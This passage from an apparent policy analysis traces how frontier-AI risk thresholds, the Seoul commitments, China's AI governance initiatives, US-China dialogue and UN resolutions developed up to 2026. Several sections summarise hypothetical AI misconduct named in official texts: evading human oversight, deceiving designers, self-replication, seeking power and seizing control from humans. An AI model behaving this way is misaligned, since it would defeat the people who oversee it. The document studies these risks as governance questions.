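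Capabilities can jump between tests, so a developer may discover that a model has already crossed a risk threshold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind therefore planned to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a single measure of model size, data, algorithms and computing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give warning early enough to leave a margin before the threshold. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the policy on 17 May, four days before the summit, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it in Seoul.

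OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would grade a model's risk in each category from low to critical, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its grades with safeguards were medium or lower, and develop it further only if they were high or lower. Under this rule, a model able to help someone with first-year biology make a biological weapon could still be released if safeguards prevented it from doing so. Release therefore depends on how well the safeguards work and who judges them.

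At Seoul the companies promised the same sequence in general terms. Before the Paris summit, each would publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", an explanation of how the company would keep risks below them, and a procedure for models that crossed a threshold. If a company could not bring a model's risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. No government endorsed a commitment that strong at Bletchley or Seoul.

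### Whose words they were

According to Ritchie and colleagues, the commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anderljung, one of Ritchie's two co-authors, also led the 2023 paper that defined frontier AI, so he is well informed but not a detached observer.

Some of the wording in the ministers' statement resembles earlier company documents. The statement refers to "autonomous replication and adaptation". Anthropic had used "autonomous replication" in September 2023, and OpenAI had used "autonomous replication, adaptation" that December. The ministers also wanted to find the level at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", while Google DeepMind's framework, published five days earlier, refers to the heightened risk from models "absent mitigation measures". Because these two texts appeared so close together, the similarity probably reflects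 a vocabulary shared by people who were already talking to each other.

Some of that vocabulary came from outside the companies. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, worked on replication tests with Anthropic, whose 2023 announcement credits the group with originating the idea of a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI's framework links to METR's page on such policies, and Google DeepMind thanks METR for its expertise. Officials contributed too. Before Bletchley, the British government asked developers about what it called "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic answered in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like every frontier developer to have such a policy. Google DeepMind then used the British phrase in its own framework, but by the third version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it had switched to "Frontier AI Safety and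 Security Frameworks", which is closer to the wording of Seoul and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The Seoul documents left out much of the precision in the developers' frameworks. Anthropic had defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI had a similar dollar figure. At Seoul, both the ministers and the companies used the word "severe" without a number. All three frameworks cover cyberattacks, but the ministers did not name them among the severe risks. The ministers also left out the automation of AI research, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both tracking. The companies' commitments name no dangerous capabilities, so each signatory chooses its own.

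The ministers' passage on weapons concerns models that could help "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons and "their means of delivery". This wording comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the ministers cite in the next sentence. No such agreed language existed for AI systems that escape their operators' control, so the drafters used terms already in use among developers and their evaluators.

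### Evading human oversight

The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting by itself without explicit human permission.

The ministers' wording is far more specific than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control". It describes behaviour that a tester can look for and separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model that could deceive its operators but never does needs different treatment from one that often does. The statement also mentions "misalignment" as something to prevent, whereas Bletchley referred only in passing to alignment with human intent. In substance, the ministers restored the clause about AI systems reducing human control that officials had cut from the Bletchley draft, but did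 not suggest that the systems "seek" anything.

The Seoul passage is more precise than the Bletchley phrase, but it does not cover the gradual handover of decisions to machines, which the Bletchley phrase was loose enough to include.

Most of the governments that had accepted only the vague phrase in November accepted the specific one in May. China's absence may have made this easier, or the developers' frameworks may have made the idea seem less like science fiction, but no published record shows why they accepted it. The ministers still avoided the word "control", but journalists used it. eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* described the pledge as concerning AI's "ability to dodge human control".

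The ministers had gone further on autonomy than Google DeepMind, whose framework treated it as a form of misuse and left "misaligned AI" for future versions. OpenAI's framework had resembled the ministers' wording more closely, but that changed within a year or so. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, in 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication and adaptation, the ministers' phrase, to its "research categories", for capabilities that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

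### Who sets the line and who checks it

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had written only that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying such thresholds, "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. Belfield hoped that later summits would turn these proposals into common standards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did with its early nuclear safeguards, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

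Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate". It must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this requirement by saying so. It may also withhold commercially sensitive information. In paragraph IV, companies undertake not to deploy a model that poses intolerable risk, but the opening paragraph allows their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as long as they publish their reasons.

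Several companies could show some progress by the Paris deadline. OpenAI (2025) described how it was meeting the commitments and cited rules from its 2023 framework, which predated them. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. These frameworks mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. They seldom cover bias, although it is easier to measure than most of the risks they include. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it dealt with bias elsewhere, and the British hosts gave a similar explanation at Bletchley.

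The companies' safety frameworks vary in quality, and all scored poorly on one demanding test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Critics could fairly call the criteria harsh for so young a field, and the scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so harsh criteria don't fully explain the low scores. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe", which the Seoul text had left undefined. Measures against loss of control were among the weakest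 parts, often little more than a list of research directions.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises without a clear justification, although the Seoul commitments allowed changes on the one condition that companies explained them publicly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally, and said that a competitor's dangerous model would not justify a dangerous model of its own. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

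There is nobody to rule on alleged breaches of the commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information. The companies that signed the commitments had promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but they had set no deadline.

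*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) traces the companies' frameworks into the EU's code of practice of July 2025 and into laws that California and New York passed later that year. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies still write the thresholds, and lawyers have yet to establish what counts as breaking them. The European code goes further on vocabulary by specifying four risks for developers to cover, including loss of control.

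Zhipu's promise has had less effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the commitments had grown to 20 signatories and that eight of these, including all three Chinese ones, had no framework. But in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had signed nothing at Seoul, published a framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a model's release, for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

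## China's governance initiatives: equal rights, sovereignty and human control

The Chinese government endorsed neither government text at Seoul, but it had already issued its own. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of mostly developing countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. At the United Nations, China's ambassador Zhang Jun submitted it under five General Assembly agenda items, including those on technology for sustainable development, information security and the convention on biological weapons.

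The initiative has a short preamble and eleven proposals. "Equal rights" appears in two of the proposals, "sovereignty" in another, "fairness" in one about bias and "human control" in one about testing. Countries are supposed to respect sovereignty and equal rights, while "R&D entities", meaning companies and laboratories, are supposed to keep AI under human control. Four sentences begin by stating what China opposes. Three are about pressure on other countries, and one is about the theft of personal information.

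### "Equal rights" and the chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers slower versions. On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech, the department extended the ban to those versions and required licences for sales to dozens of other countries, to keep chips from reaching China through them. Chinese officials had presumably finished the initiative by then, so it was not a response to the new rule, but the original ban had been in force for a year.

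The proposal that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" reads as a reply to these controls. The right belongs to countries "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and the mention of social systems protects a Communist state more than a country like Kenya. The proposal also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and disruption of the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats use the latter phrase for sanctions and export controls that the Security Council has not approved. The Netherlands and Japan had joined the American restrictions on chipmaking equipment earlier in 2023, so the complaint about exclusive groups also had an obvious target.

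"Equal rights" means something else in the last proposal, where it appears with "equal opportunities" and "equal rules" in a passage about giving developing countries a greater voice, assistance and help in closing the gap in AI. Of the three phrases, "equal opportunities" was the one that lasted at the UN. A country can meet the demand about supply chains by leaving others alone, but meeting the demand about assistance requires spending money or sharing technology. China mainly wanted to be left alone, since it had its own engineers and companies and would have been more likely to give assistance than to receive it. Using the same two words for both demands combined China's grievance about chips and poorer countries' need for help into a single claim.

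The Chinese drafters also called for making AI technologies public "under open-source terms", and they put this in the proposal on equal rights, far from the one on testing. Three months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had argued that no regulator can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it. The Chinese drafters treated open release as a matter of access. Developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have since published many models that anyone can download, which has given that line of the initiative more practical effect than most others.

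### Sovereignty as non-interference

The word "sovereignty" appears twice, both times in the second proposal, and means freedom from outside interference through AI. The first use is in a call for countries to respect the "national sovereignty" of others, and to obey their laws, when supplying them with AI products and services. The second is in a statement opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

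The sovereignty proposal of 2023 applies to AI the demands that China had already made about information technology and data. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct for information security at the UN. Under a revised version in 2015, states would agree not to use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs or to undermine one another's political, economic and social stability. Western governments rejected it, largely because a government could use such a rule to justify censorship. In 2020 China added, in its Global Initiative on Data Security, that states should respect one another's jurisdiction over data and that companies should obey the law of the country where they operate.

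It also matched a rule that China had just adopted at home. Since August 2023, anyone offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent the service from producing content that incites people to subvert the state. Regulators can have non-compliant foreign services blocked. A foreign government that accepted the initiative would therefore accept, in principle, that its companies' chatbots must follow such rules in China.

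The proposal could still appeal to governments with no interest in censorship. A country that faces an election and has little capacity to detect fabricated videos has good reason to object to foreign disinformation. The Bletchley governments were also worried about disinformation, but they classed it as a risk that frontier systems might amplify, whereas the Chinese drafters classed it as one state's violation of another's sovereignty. Under the Chinese description, a government that uses AI to deceive its own citizens commits no such violation.

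European politicians often use "sovereignty" to mean a country's control over the AI it depends on, but the initiative does not use the word in that sense. Chinese officials share the concern, but at home they usually call it self-reliance, and in the initiative it appears as opposition to "technological monopolies".

### "Always remains under human control"

The fifth proposal calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. A committee of experts under China's science ministry had used nearly the same words in its September 2021 ethical norms for AI, so this demand was not a response to Bletchley or to the extinction warnings of spring 2023. The norms explained part of what human control meant: people must be free to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with it and to stop a system at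 any time.

Control had an older meaning in Chinese technology policy. In 2015 banking regulators wanted banks to buy equipment that was "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*), and foreign suppliers understood this as an instruction to buy Chinese equipment. A machine is controllable in this sense if China, rather than a foreign manufacturer, decides what it does. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called for AI to develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way, and a 2019 set of governance principles made "secure and controllable" one of its eight headings. By 2023 the term could refer to the state's control over a technology, an operator's control over a machine, or both.

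Another difficulty for English readers is that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The official translation of the initiative generally uses "security", while a later Chinese document on the same subject has "Safety" in its English title, although a cybersecurity committee wrote it. The translator's choice of word is therefore weak evidence of whether officials were thinking of accidents or enemies.

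The Chinese phrase is more demanding than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control", because "always" allows no exceptions, but it is less informative. The initiative does not explain how people might lose control or mention alignment in the technical sense. It uses "align" for aligning AI with "humanity's common values", a list of six that the Chinese government regularly uses in its diplomacy. The phrase on human control may have made it easier for China to accept Bletchley's wording two weeks later, since a government that had already called for human control could hardly deny that control was an issue.

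SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, considered the initiative's emphasis on security and controllability consistent with what China had long said about digital technologies. It also reported that Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet regulator, had proposed using the initiative as a guiding framework for Chinese standards. Gao made the proposal at the standards week of TC260, the committee that went on to write the most detailed Chinese texts on AI risk. The meeting took place in early November 2023, while Wu Zhaohui was presenting China's position at Bletchley.

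### How loss of control entered the official texts

Chinese scientists were using the vocabulary of frontier risk before their government did. The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements, took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The convenors were Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu; Yoshua Bengio; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In their joint statement, they warned of "uncontrolled frontier AI development". Yao and Zhang signed it at about the time the Chinese government was preparing to send a delegation to a summit on frontier AI.

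In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power and influence, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do any of these things. The line about power and influence resembles the clause about AI systems seeking influence that officials had cut from the Bletchley draft. Two months later the ministers at Seoul, without China, wrote of systems that replicate "without explicit human" permission, so Chinese signatories had accepted this idea in writing before it appeared in any summit document.

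The dates do not quite support the conclusion that these scientists brought loss of control into Chinese policy. TC260 published technical requirements for generative AI services at the end of February, shortly before the Beijing meeting. Most of the document is about forbidden content and training data, but its introduction advises companies to watch for long-term risks and to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The committee's staff could have taken the idea from the Ditchley statement, the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation, the Bletchley Declaration or several companies' safety frameworks, all of which were already public.

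Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy, was a personal link, though. He chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms and also took part in the Dialogues. Xue, Yao and Zhang helped write an article on extreme AI risks published in *Science* in May 2024. They had access to officials and knew the foreign arguments well, so they could plausibly have passed on foreign terms, although no published drafting record shows that any of them supplied a particular phrase.

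The World AI Conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance in July 2024, after Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. The declaration calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" in the development of AI. These terms are close to the adjectives in the 2023 initiative, whose English version has "equitable" instead of "fairness". The Chinese government hosted the conference, and the declaration does not list endorsing countries. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it does not define "fairness", so it is unclear whether the term applies to people or states.

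TC260 was much more specific two months later. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it presented as a way to carry out Xi's initiative, divides risks into those inherent in the technology (in models, data and systems) and those that arise from its use (in cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics). The last ethical risk listed is that AI may become uncontrollable in future, with systems that acquire outside resources by themselves, replicate, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The Bletchley governments had not agreed to such vivid language, and the Seoul ministers had avoided attributing motives to machines.

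The committee put loss of control at the end of a long list, under ethics, and its framework is voluntary. China's rules on content, by contrast, are law, and regulators enforce them. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 generative AI services, each of which had to pass a security assessment consisting largely of questions that a chatbot should refuse or answer in an approved way.

The advice became stronger in version 2.0 of the framework, published in September 2025. The committee added a principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control (*shikong*, also the ordinary word for a car going out of control), and described loss of control as a threat to human survival and development. The principle also includes the 2023 initiative's phrase about keeping AI under human control. The committee warned that defects in an open model can spread to everything built on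 it, and that criminals can adapt such a model for their own use. The initiative had recommended open-source terms without this warning, so China's technical experts were by then more worried about open release than its diplomats had been.

Human control was also the scientists' main subject when the Dialogues met in Shanghai in July 2025. In their statement, they discussed how to ensure that advanced AI systems are aligned and under human control, and asked developers to demonstrate safety before deploying powerful models. Version 2.0 came out less than two months later, too soon for the statement to have influenced much of it.

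"Frontier AI" has been adopted less widely in China. *Qianyan*, the Chinese word for "frontier", had long meant the forefront of research, as it did when a science minister used it in 2018. The sense that implies danger has been used mainly by Chinese laboratories and companies, as in the risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and in the voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. Government texts usually refer just to AI. One possible reason is that a category covering only the most advanced models would invite foreign scrutiny of a handful of Chinese companies. Beijing may also see no use for a term that another government had made the theme of a summit.

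### An organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Li Qiang published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered there. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and wanted all countries to have equal rights to use it. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own action plan, *Winning the Race*, in which it promised to export complete American AI systems to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

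The Chinese plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, next to safety and controllability. Most of its points are about development, including digital infrastructure, data, energy, open-source communities and the use of AI in industry and public services. One point covers safety, with familiar measures such as risk assessment and managing risks by level. By contrast, the ministers in Seoul had dealt with risk first and at greatest length.

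China's 2023 initiative had backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an institution "to govern AI". Li's proposed organisation would be a new body on Chinese soil, and its name refers to cooperation instead of governance. The name may have been a concession to governments that dislike the idea of a world regulator. Creating a new body also gave China more say over the design than it would have had at the UN, where every word would have gone through committee readings.

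Xi promoted the organisation again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea in autumn 2025. In 2026 it was still not part of China's talks with the United States. Beijing's list of results from Xi's state visit to Washington in September does not mention it, nor does the official Chinese account of his meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November.

### Diplomacy or a real interest?

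There are good reasons to read the development language as diplomacy. SESEC expected the emphasis on developing countries to bring China economic benefits, particularly in the global south, and to strengthen its leadership among them. Countries that buy Chinese models, chips and cloud services may also support China at the UN. The "equal rights" language commits the Chinese government to very little, because the initiative attaches no fund or institution to it and does not oblige China to share any particular technology. It also presents the dispute between China and the United States over chips as a matter of justice for other countries. China has export controls of its own, including on rare earths, and has used them as leverage against Washington, which is hard to reconcile with its objection to disrupting supply chains.

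China's claim about unequal access to AI suits its interests, but it can still be true. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI, and found that American and Chinese companies ran most of them. A government without such a centre has to rent computing power abroad or do without. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips freely but capped sales to more than a hundred other countries. These included countries with no part in the dispute between the United States and China, such as India, Brazil and Poland, a member of the European Union. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Any of these governments could have used the language of China's 2023 initiative to object, whether or not they cared about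 China's position.

The Oxford figures also count against China, because a country that rents from a Chinese company is no more independent than one that rents from an American one. China's interest in development is more than a slogan if it provides things that recipients can keep. Its capacity-building plan of September 2024 promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, which is modest help. Open models help more, since a university in Nairobi can run and modify one without asking permission, as long as it has the computers. On this evidence, the demand reflects a real interest of poorer countries, but China has chosen the parts that match its own interests. It has pressed hard against export controls and offered little money for data centres.

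Against the equality argument, the security officials who wrote the American rules argue that chips that train a civilian model can also train a military one, and that nobody can be certain who uses them once they have left the country. If this is right, an equal right to the most advanced hardware is also a right to a weapon. The initiative contains no response beyond a call for countries, "especially major countries", to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. But the officials' argument justifies controls on China much better than it justified a cap on chip exports to Poland.

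### One agreement with two names

The American and Chinese governments began talks on AI under Joe Biden. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the talks to his meeting with Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation used the Geneva meeting partly to protest against American restrictions, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

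The idea came back when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new dialogue first, through its foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on 19 May. According to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to promote AI's development and "improve the governance of AI". The White House had made no formal announcement by then, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted, although Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed the dialogue in interviews.

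In 2026, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "fearmongering" meant to give America the advantage (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Even so, Bessent raised the idea of a channel for AI incidents with Chinese officials shortly before Xi's state visit. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes the American proposal as an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

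The White House published the result late on Friday, 25 September, and the Chinese government followed on Saturday. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which the State Council also released.

| | White House | Chinese government |
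|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Subject | risks and benefits of SI | risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | not mentioned |

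The passages on the dialogue otherwise match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated a single English text and each government then inserted its own noun. The two governments' accounts differ on whether the noun was part of the deal. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that, when journalists in Beijing asked, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China "respects their choice of the term" and added that the parties could have more exchanges "to seek consensus". China would have no need to seek consensus if it had already agreed. The reply avoided contradicting Trump during a friendly week without committing China to anything.

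According to the Korea Times, Trump wants all American documents to use the new name because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". That reason has little to do with risk. Since Bostrom's book, researchers have used "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds people in practically every field. The word now appears in an agreement between the two leading AI powers, but without that meaning, because the White House uses it for AI in general, including spam filters.

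Someone who takes "super intelligence" in the older sense would expect the incident channel to carry alerts only about extraordinarily capable systems, while the Chinese wording covers any AI. Neither text defines an incident or includes the American proposal's test of a threat to national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had explained what either government would have to tell the other.

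China's own vocabulary is missing too. Neither version of the passage mentions human control, equal rights, sovereignty or even governance, the word Guo had used in May. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had made clear that the American side left out governance deliberately, or at least welcomed its absence. Stan quotes him as insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments' accounts of the visit do mention "fairness", but as part of the "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" on which they want to base relations between the two countries. Xi had to supply the safety language himself, telling Trump in Washington that the two countries could "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That pairing comes from the 2023 initiative, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took its headline from another such phrase.

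### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The quoted phrase is close in meaning to the Chinese demand for human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) presents Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit, as the place where the dialogue would go forward.

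On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. The new measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, which had been one way round the earlier rules. The department was therefore further restricting what China's 2023 initiative called an equal right to develop AI, just as the two governments were preparing to talk about shared risks.

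Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The 2023 initiative used the same English phrase but gave the duty to companies and laboratories, whereas in Shenzhen Xi gave it to the Chinese and U.S. governments. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

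A day later Bessent announced something more definite on American television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement three times, with a different scope each time. He first said humans would be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI would not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" would be launched without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version of the agreement but might be allowed under the other two. A written text would settle the scope, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and it does not refer to the new dialogue by name.

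In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of the meeting. The promise Bessent described would extend that principle to much of warfare.

Trump and Xi agreed to a written text with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and comment on UN reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court, but they do not mention AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the US government had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

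## The United Nations: from "equal rights" to "equal opportunities"

In October 2023 China's ambassador circulated the Global AI Governance Initiative at the United Nations as document A/78/565. Eight months later the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI without a vote, with the United States among its sponsors. The Chinese drafters kept the initiative's concern for poorer countries but dropped its claim to equal rights, its complaint about coercive measures and its defence of sovereignty. They also borrowed a good deal of wording from an American resolution that the Assembly had adopted in March 2024.

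### Two resolutions in 2024

On 11 March 2024, the United States and 54 other countries, among them Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, submitted an American draft resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it ten days later as resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears 23 times in the body of the resolution, and the American government supplied it. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the phrase to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*, a senior official told reporters that the administration had tried to carry the order's definitions of trustworthiness and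 reliability into a text that other countries could accept. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the phrase was agreed language at the UN, and diplomats there have kept using it.

In the preamble, the Assembly warns that AI designed or used improperly or maliciously could hold back progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set for 2030. It lists wider digital divides, bias, discrimination, damage to reliable information, invasions of privacy, accidents and threats from malicious actors. Four months earlier, at Bletchley, the American government had endorsed a sentence on "catastrophic" harm. The UN text does not use that word, and its closest reference to frontier AI is one mention of "advanced" systems in a clause on sharing information. Much of the difference is due to the audience. Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led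 Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024) reported that Washington went to the UN after complaints that earlier AI agreements had left out developing countries. Most of those countries had not been at Bletchley.

China tabled its own text on 25 June with 27 other countries, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 July as resolution 78/311. Only four of these first sponsors (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) had also been first sponsors of the American text. None of the 28 belonged to the G7, and they included Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela, all then under American sanctions. The two groups had largely merged by the time each resolution was adopted. China joined the 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, at the last minute according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024), and the United States was one of more than 140 sponsors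 of the Chinese one.

The Chinese sponsors saw the gap between countries as the main problem. In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly notes "with concern" that AI divides continue to widen, and calls poverty the greatest global challenge for sustainable development. "Capacity-building" appears 21 times, compared with five in the American resolution. The wording about the danger from AI itself is also more tentative. In March the Assembly had said that improper or malicious AI systems "pose risks", but in July it said that they "could pose potential risks and challenges".

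Both resolutions begin their operative part with the same promise, word for word, to bridge the divides "between and within countries", but neither creates a fund. The Chinese text encourages governments to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase already used in the American text. This condition lets the technology's owner refuse. The only definite instruction in the Chinese text is a request for the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the difficulties that developing countries face.

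### The initiative beside the resolution

The table sets phrases from the initiative, as Zhang circulated it, beside their nearest equivalents in the resolution.

| China's initiative, October 2023 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| All countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI" | Member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI |
| Opposition to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI |
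| AI technologies open to the public "under open-source terms" | "Positive benefits" of open source, "as well as the potential risks" |
| "Fairness and non-discrimination" in data and algorithms | "Proactive measures to counteract racism, discrimination and other forms of algorithmic bias" |
| An international institution "to govern AI" | A "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation |
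| Respect for "national sovereignty" | No equivalent, though help should follow "national needs, policies and priorities" |
| AI that "always remains under human control" | No equivalent |

Like "inclusive" at Bletchley, "equal opportunities" gives a country little to demand unless somebody has a duty to provide them, and the resolution assigns that duty to nobody. The phrase appears in the preamble but not in any operative paragraph. The word "rights" remains later in the same sentence, but it refers only to the intellectual property rights of the technology's owners.

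The Chinese drafters already had a milder phrase available, because the initiative's last proposal listed "equal opportunities" between "equal rights" and "equal rules". The phrase also echoed the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which only the United States had voted against. American negotiators may well have preferred opportunities to rights in 2024 too, although no published account says they asked for the change. Chinese officials wanted American support and could have made the change themselves.

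The sentence about "actions inconsistent with international law" could refer to almost anything. China considers American sanctions and chip controls unlawful and can read the sentence as a criticism of them, while the United States considers them lawful and can read it as a criticism of somebody else. This also looks like agreed language. In the 2030 Agenda, which both 2024 resolutions reaffirm, UN members urged one another to refrain from unilateral economic measures not in accordance with international law and the Charter. The 2024 sentence mentions the law and the Charter but omits "unilateral" and "economic", which would have made clear what kind of action the drafters meant.

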